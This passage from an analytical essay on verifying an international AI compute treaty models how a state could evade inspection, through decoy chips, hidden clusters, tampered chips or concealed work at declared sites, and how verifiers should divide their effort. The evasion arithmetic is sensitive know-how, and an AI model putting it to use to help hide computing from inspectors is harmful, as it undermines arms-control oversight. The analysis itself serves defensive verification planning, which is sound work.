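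Decoys are much less likely to be caught if the state needs little computing. With 100,000 decoys among a million chips, ten random checks a month would almost certainly find one within ten months. With 5,000 decoys, the chance would be only 39%, and the hidden site would draw about 4 megawatts, so satellites would be unlikely to notice it. But 5,000 chips are just 0.5% of the declared fleet, a discrepancy that meters could hardly detect, so the state could instead leave the genuine chips in their racks and lie about a little of their work.

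Rare inspections also help a state that uses decoys. Suppose inspectors visit a site once every five years, at a random time, and check 29 chips. If the state spends three months installing decoys and nine and a half months training a model, the chance that inspectors find a fake in that time is about 20%. The search for the secret site raises the total chance of detection to 60%, slightly below the break-even point. This plan only works if nobody monitors the site between visits, and in that case the state could run the forbidden job on its genuine chips and wouldn't need decoys.

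The last condition is time. The model so far assumes that a state loses the whole gain when the verifier catches it. But a state that has already trained its model, or used it to find weaknesses in a rival's software, keeps some of the benefit. If it keeps a share k of the gain, cheating pays when:

**p < (G − C) ÷ ((1 − k)G + L)**

In the example, a state that keeps half the gain after being caught would find a hidden cluster worthwhile at any chance of detection below 95%, compared with 63% before. Decoys, with a 75% chance of detection, would have an expected gain of almost $20 billion. The more of the gain a state keeps, the more it values speed over secrecy.

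A state in a hurry would probably turn to chips it already controls, as Iraq turned to its declared reactor fuel in 1990. If it has an empty building with enough power, it could move genuine chips there and leave decoys behind for a few months. If it doesn't, cheating inside the declared data centre would be faster. Baker and colleagues suggest storing records of declared work securely so that verifiers can re-examine them when their methods improve. That might deter a project that needs years of secrecy, but it would do much less to deter a state that only wants a lead of a few months.

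### The routes side by side

| | Cost | Scale | What would expose it | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cluster with untraced chips | Chips, a secret site and its staff | As many chips as the state can get without a record; large sites are harder to hide | Construction, power, heat, supply records, informants | Unmonitored computing, possibly for years |
| Hidden cluster with decoys | The fakes, the same site and staff, and the lost declared work | A share of the declared fleet, limited by random checks | All the site's traces, plus fakes in racks and missing output | The same computing, moved out of declared sites |
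| Chips altered at the factory | Little per chip, but an early commitment and access to chip design | Potentially the whole fleet, limited by the error of separate meters | Power meters, teardowns, design documents, engineers | Extra computing at declared sites while the verifier trusts the chips |
| Forbidden work on genuine chips | Almost no new equipment | The slack in compute accounting | Re-running samples of the work, accounting, staff | Immediate, but the results must get past any network taps |

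Decoys are a worse option than a hidden cluster because they also require a secret site and, unlike a hidden cluster, are exposed to rack inspections.

### Can large sites be hidden, and can tampering scale?

Some analysts think a state can't hide a large site. The AI Futures Project's hope of tracing 98.5% of existing chips rests partly on this view. A cluster of 100,000 H100e at one site would draw nearly nine times the 10 megawatts at which Clymer's program became reliable, but nobody had disguised the buildings in the program's sample. If these analysts are right and the search for the site succeeds 90% of the time, the hidden cluster faces a 91% chance of detection with early-bought chips and 95% with decoys. Where the state got its chips would then matter little, and it would look for ways to cheat inside its declared data centres.

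Ansari's argument that tampering can't scale is convincing for chips that somebody has to edit one by one, which is the least practical form of substitution. It doesn't cover the other two forms, decoys and a change at the factory.

It's also reasonable to doubt both claims. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both on-chip and off-chip verification until research makes substantial progress, and they are unsure how well informants or satellite images would fill the gap. If the search for the site and the rack inspections each succeeded only 20% of the time, the chance of detection would be 28% for a cluster with early-bought chips and 36% for one with decoys. Either way of cheating would be comfortably profitable. Using early-bought chips would be worth about $12 billion more to the state in the example, but it might give that up if decoys got it the chips a year sooner.

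## How should verification effort be divided?

Any ranking of ways to cheat depends on the odds of detection, which change with the verifier's effort. A state that wants to stay hidden will take the least guarded route, so the verifier should add effort there until another route is less guarded. Adding effort to a route that is already well guarded doesn't make the state's best option any worse.

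The rule has two limits. First, a weak route is tolerable if it can't supply enough computing to break the agreement. A loophole that yields 500 chips hardly matters when the threshold is several thousand. Second, some checks barely improve however much effort the verifier puts into them. The verifier may then do better to reduce what the state could gain by cheating, for example by limiting how much data can leave a declared site.

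### Eight units of effort

This example uses the same invented state as before, which wants 100,000 H100e, and the same assumed chances of detection: 50% for searching for a hidden site, 50% for inspecting racks for decoys, 10% for tracing chips bought before the agreement, and 60% for spotting forbidden work on declared chips.

Now suppose the verifier has eight more units of money, and each unit cuts one check's chance of missing the violation by a fifth. It can spend them on supply-chain tracking (which helps trace old chips), on chip checks (which help find decoys), or on facility monitoring, meaning taps, meters and re-running work at declared sites. The search for hidden sites stays at 50% for now.

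| Where the eight units go | Hidden cluster, early-bought chips | Hidden cluster, decoys | Forbidden work on declared chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent yet | 55% | 75% | 60% |
| All eight on chip checks | 55% | 96% | 60% |
| Three on tracking, three on facilities, two on chips | 77% | 84% | 80% |
| Four on tracking, three on facilities, one on chips | 82% | 80% | 80% |

The last row follows the rule. The first unit goes to tracking, which raises the early-bought cluster from 55% to 64%. Forbidden work is then the weakest route at 60%, so the second unit goes to facilities. Tracking and facilities then alternate until the seventh unit, the only one to go to chip checks, because decoys have by then become the weakest route. Putting everything into chip checks would make decoys almost hopeless but leave the state's best option, the early-bought cluster, at 55%. An almost even split does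 nearly as well as the rule, so a verifier with rough estimates loses little by spreading its money.

Chips altered at the factory never become the weakest route, because this example assumes that separate meters already catch them 80% of the time.

How much the verifier should spend depends on what cheating is worth. With a gain of $100 billion and a penalty of $50 billion, cheating stops being profitable when the chance of detection reaches 63% to 65%, and the first two units are just enough to reach that on every route. If the gain were $200 billion, the break-even point would rise to about 78% or 79%, and the verifier would need all eight units.

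Checks that work against several routes at once deserve money even if they improve slowly. When the routes are equally weak, a unit spent on informants, who might expose any route, is as useful as a unit spent on specialised checking if it cuts the chance of a miss by about 7% on every route. A unit spent searching for hidden sites, which could reveal both kinds of hidden cluster, has to cut that chance by about 11% for both kinds to be as useful.

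Nobody knows the real odds of detecting each kind of cheating, but a verifier could measure some of them. It could hide dummy accelerators in its own data centres and see whether inspectors find them, or pay a team to fake records of work and see whether the accounting exposes the fakes. Baker and colleagues recommend this sort of adversarial testing and suggest that intelligence agencies or an international competition could provide it. Tracing old chips would be much harder to test, because an exercise can't recreate years of resale through brokers.

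### Why track chips before searching for buildings?

The example gives half its money to tracking because it assumes that investigators start with poor odds. Scher and Thiergart set a similar priority for different reasons, giving three arguments for following chips and their supply chain before searching for secret data centres.

Scher and Thiergart mainly argue that the data centres worth worrying about may be too small to find. Because developers can now spread a training run over several places, a state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres in the world already have more than 10 megawatts. They also point out that the American navy alone has at least 100 reactors that can each produce tens of megawatts or more, so a government could find the power. The amount of work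 chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, computing that needs 6 megawatts today would need about 1.5 in three years.

Opening every large data centre to foreign inspectors would also be intrusive. It would cause a lot of resentment and yield little information, because most data centres are irrelevant to an AI agreement, and some of those run classified government networks. In 2024 AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use, according to a Goldman Sachs figure that Scher and Thiergart cite. That share has probably grown since, which weakens this argument somewhat.

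Their last argument is that the supply chain is narrow. Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, and those factories depend on a few kinds of specialised machine. Scher and Thiergart think tracking the machines could prevent covert chip production for years.

They recommend watching buildings as well as chips, and think that a focus on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, because companies are less able to hide things than states are. They also accept that a search could work if the agreement only had to find sites with more than about 50,000 chips. The balance therefore depends on the threshold. An agreement that starts at hundreds of thousands of chips in one place can rely heavily on satellites and power data, while one that starts at a few thousand has to rely on tracking and informants.

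The most serious objection to a registry is that millions of AI chips were already in use before anyone tracked them. Scher and Thiergart acknowledged this in 2024, and the stock has grown enormously since. But this growth is also a reason to start tracking. If the world's stock grows as the AI Futures Project assumes, chips made after 2025 will make up nearly nine-tenths of it by the start of 2029. Each year without a registry adds another large batch of chips whose history somebody would have to reconstruct.

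Chip supply is harder to track in a country that makes its own chips than in one that imports them, because export records and customs data cover little of it. In the United States or China, tracking the supply would require inspectors inside chip factories and packaging plants, which is at least as intrusive as inspecting data centres. These inspections would have to start early despite the political difficulty, because a factory left unwatched for a year can make enough chips to fill a warehouse.

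States outside the agreement could host a cluster for a member or rent it computing power. To limit this, Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative states. Scher and Thiergart also want chips in fewer countries, since fewer governments would then have to agree, but they warn that tighter American controls could reduce American influence and speed up China's own chip industry. Ansari cites a game-theory study that reached a similar conclusion about overly strict controls. Tracking chips is still more useful here than searching for buildings, because a registry can show that chips went to a non-member even when inspectors can't follow them there.

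### What chip checks are still for

In the worked example, chip checks get one-eighth of the verification effort. Tracking depends on these checks, because if decoys are counted as real chips, data-centre stock will appear to match factory output even when real chips are missing.

The checks can be modest for this purpose, because the quick identity and performance tests on a random sample would expose dead boards and most weak replicas. Compute accounting also needs the performance test.

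Network taps and meters need chip-level assurance too. The inspected state may worry that a foreign device in its data centre could be used for spying or sabotage, while the verifier may worry that the device could be altered or replaced after installation. Baker and colleagues would have both sides use the same simple, openly published designs, and perhaps develop them together. The inspected state could scan the devices, take some apart and restrict what they can send. The verifier could build them through suppliers it trusts, put them in tamper-evident cases and open a random sample of the cases. If the state had altered 1% of the taps and the test always recognised an altered one, checking 299 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

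Cankaya's working draft is stricter about trust. It has each side treat any processor that it didn't make and assemble at home as untrusted, even after inspecting it. The taps would therefore have a fixed function that nobody can reprogram, and several taps from separate supply chains would compute the same hashes for each side to compare. Even an attack that the state had rehearsed in secret on its own copies would then have to defeat several different devices at once and keep doing so.

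These devices make substitution much less damaging. A verifier that relies on a chip's own records has to establish that the chip contains no backdoor, and nobody can yet do that for a whole accelerator. With working taps and meters, the verifier only has to establish that a chip of roughly the declared speed is in the rack. The guards and inspectors in Cankaya's system only have to check that the right devices are installed and wired, so they can skip examining the silicon in depth, which is the slowest and most disputed test.

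Despite the poor record of security hardware, Baker and colleagues think these devices are easier to secure than accelerators because designers can keep them simple and don't have to trade security for speed.

But the protection weakens over time. Suppose the meters' margin of error at a site can hide the work of 50,000 H100e. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, 50,000 chips two years from now could do what would take 450,000 today. Baker and colleagues therefore expect off-chip monitoring to work best in the early years of an agreement. Later, the verifier would need more precise measurements or on-chip records, and chip-level assurance would become more important again.

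### What could start at once?

A sensible split also depends on which verification mechanisms are ready to use. Ansari's survey of twenty mechanisms found that the ones a treaty most needs, such as on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and hardware off-switches, are also the least mature. Most of those ready today rely on in-person inspections or on information that companies and customs offices already hold.

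| Measure | When it could start | What the inspected state must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and national intelligence | Already in use | Nothing that needs its consent |
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | At once | Inspectors in its data centres |
| Whistleblower channels and interviews | At once | Private contact between its staff and foreigners |
| Registry of chips and owners | Within a year | Disclosure of who owns which chips, and where |
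| Location checks by signal delay | Soon, for chips that hold a secure key | Chips that stay online and reveal their rough position |
| Taps, meters and re-running of work | Months to years | Foreign devices in its data centres |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Temporary access to every chip |
| Security features in new chips | 2 to 8 years | Outside scrutiny of its chip designs |

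The technically simple measures can be politically difficult. Allowing a foreign inspector into the server hall is a large concession, and Scher and Thiergart say that such access replaces the missing technology. More advanced tools could reduce the number of visits. A location check, for example, needs only several dozen servers around the world, and Ansari cites an estimate that they would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips could protect the key this check relies on against a capable state.

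Taps and meters are the hardest to predict a readiness date for. Cankaya's design targets are a system that uses existing supply chains, takes weeks or months to deploy, and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. For a million chips at $30,000 each, that means less than $3 billion, ideally less than $300 million. Baker and colleagues list the software for analysing the tapped data as an open problem, and Scher and Thiergart think a data centre trusted by both sides could take years of joint work.

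A simpler control on declared sites might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow links could carry text answers to users but not the far larger volume of data that chips normally exchange in training. Inspectors would have to check the cabling but would not see any code. But training methods need less and less communication, and Ansari cites researchers who already consider the long-term value of such limits questionable.

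On-chip mechanisms would take the longest to put in place. Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that development would take 18 months to four years and deployment another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If companies began at the start of 2027, the mechanisms would be in wide use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari still relied on this estimate in April 2026 and found no working prototype of an on-chip meter in the literature.

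Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They estimate two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including a little over a year for those chips to become a large share of the world's stock. The two estimates differ mostly over this last stage, and recent growth supports the shorter one, because a stock that doubles every year consists mostly of chips less than two years old.

An agreement that limited the production of new chips would slow this turnover, though, and the old chips, which have no meters or locks, would make up most of the stock for much longer. Governments that want both a production cap and on-chip verification would have to let factories make replacements for old chips, and would have to collect each old chip as its replacement arrives.

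Secure processors added to existing servers would avoid the wait for new accelerators. Scher and Thiergart estimate that they would take one or two years to develop and about another year to make and install. Installing the processors requires access to every chip, so they can't help with chips that nobody has found. Tracing the old stock therefore has to come first.

The features with the strongest guarantees also meet the most political resistance. Ansari argues that better engineering can't remove this conflict, because the ability to disable chips remotely would give the few countries that produce them power over all the others. One proposal is to require approval from all or most of a fixed group of governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Ansari also warns that chip production may have spread by about the time the mechanisms are developed, so a few governments could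 no longer require them in every new chip.

### What do the proposals put first?

Baker and colleagues list fourteen priorities for research and infrastructure. They chose problems that are difficult, neglected and important, and left out technology that governments could easily abuse, such as better lie detectors. Three items apply to everything: more funding, pilot projects and adversarial testing. Of the eleven technical items, four concern the AI chips themselves:

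- software that can establish what a chip is really running, even if its owner tries to disguise the work;
- a way to check that a scanned chip matches its design files;
- well-tested, openly published designs for security features;
- the adoption of those designs by the leading chipmakers.

The other seven items on the list concern checks from outside the chip, including taps and the software to interpret them, small computing clusters that both sides can guard, sensors, and tamper-proof server cases. They also include tests for records engineered to survive a partial re-run and better predictions of how much power a given job should use. Only the comparison of scans with design files directly targets altered chips, which supports the small share for chip checks in the worked example. The list doesn't cover informants or spying, which Baker and colleagues left out partly because their research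 was unclassified.

They would begin with development and pilot projects, then have the best available attackers test the equipment, and only then ask manufacturers to produce it at scale. This order protects the scarcest resource, the time of top security teams and chip companies. Funding has been tiny so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure processors that would sit beside AI chips, about the price of 137 H100s, and expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

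Scher and Thiergart list what can't wait for a political crisis: secure add-on processors, a mutually trusted data centre, tracking of existing chips and the supply chain, inference-only chips, and stronger protection against the theft of model weights. They are least sure of inference-only chips, which would take at least two years and might never withstand a determined state. To help track existing chips, they suggest that governments follow resales closely, require large computing providers to report where their AI data centres are, and offer tax breaks to universities and small companies that move their chips into large shared sites. They advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where inspections would be much harder to negotiate.

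As Rahman describes it, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) above 10^23 operations and register clusters faster than 16 H100s.

Older chips most clearly illustrate Rahman's case for counting memory as well as speed. Fifty of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100s stay within the speed limit but together hold 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times the memory limit the institute has since proposed. Rahman would add chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and forensic accounting.

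Sixteen H100s cost roughly $480,000, so the draft's registration requirement would cover many university laboratories and small companies. Baker and colleagues use a threshold of thousands of chips, which would exempt them. The lower limit prevents small distributed training runs, but it also gives inspectors far more sites to visit and far more innocent discrepancies to explain. A verifier with limited staff might do better to register small clusters without routinely inspecting them, and use the records mainly to trace chips.

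### An order of work

The most useful preparation for an agreement made in the next year or two would happen before anyone signs. Governments could start recording new chip sales and resales now, under their own laws, and test taps and meters together in a data centre where neither side keeps secrets. Both steps are worth taking even if the talks fail, because the records would also help with export controls and the tests with domestic rules.

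When the agreement takes effect, each state would declare its chips, unfinished parts and chip-making machines. Inspectors would halt movements between sites while they counted, run identity and performance checks on a random sample, and install seals and cameras. Whistleblower channels and interviews would start the same week. Inspectors would also go immediately to the chip factories and packaging plants, because new output is the easiest thing to track from the start and the hardest to reconstruct later.

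The first year's money would go mainly to tracing old chips, as in the worked example, and to monitoring declared sites. Rough meters on each rack and taps on external network links could come before precise meters on every chip. Teardowns would be rare and would serve mainly to show that inspectors can demand them, but there would be more if identity checks turned up something odd. Satellite searches would continue on a modest budget and concentrate on places where records, tips or electricity data already gave a reason to look.

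Over the following two or three years, the verifier could add secure processors to the chips it had found and begin re-running samples of declared work. It would also have to re-estimate the odds on each route, much as the IAEA revises its analysis of a state's paths to a bomb, because success against one route moves the cheating to another. Once tracing works well, decoys become a more attractive source of chips, so rack inspections would deserve more than one unit of effort in eight.

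Under an agreement made in the 2030s, after chips with built-in meters or locks have become common, most declared chips could report their own work, and a stolen one might stop working without a licence. The largest risk would then be a flaw or backdoor shared by a whole production run, so chip-level assurance would need a much larger share of the budget. The verifier would examine designs before production, take apart samples from every batch and control the keys used to issue licences. Independent meters would still be worth their cost, since they limit how much work a backdoor could hide.

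Supply tracking would narrow to the factories, where someone might make chips without the new features, and the surviving older chips, which would have no locks. Searching for hidden buildings would probably be less useful than it is now, because each site would need less power for the same computing.
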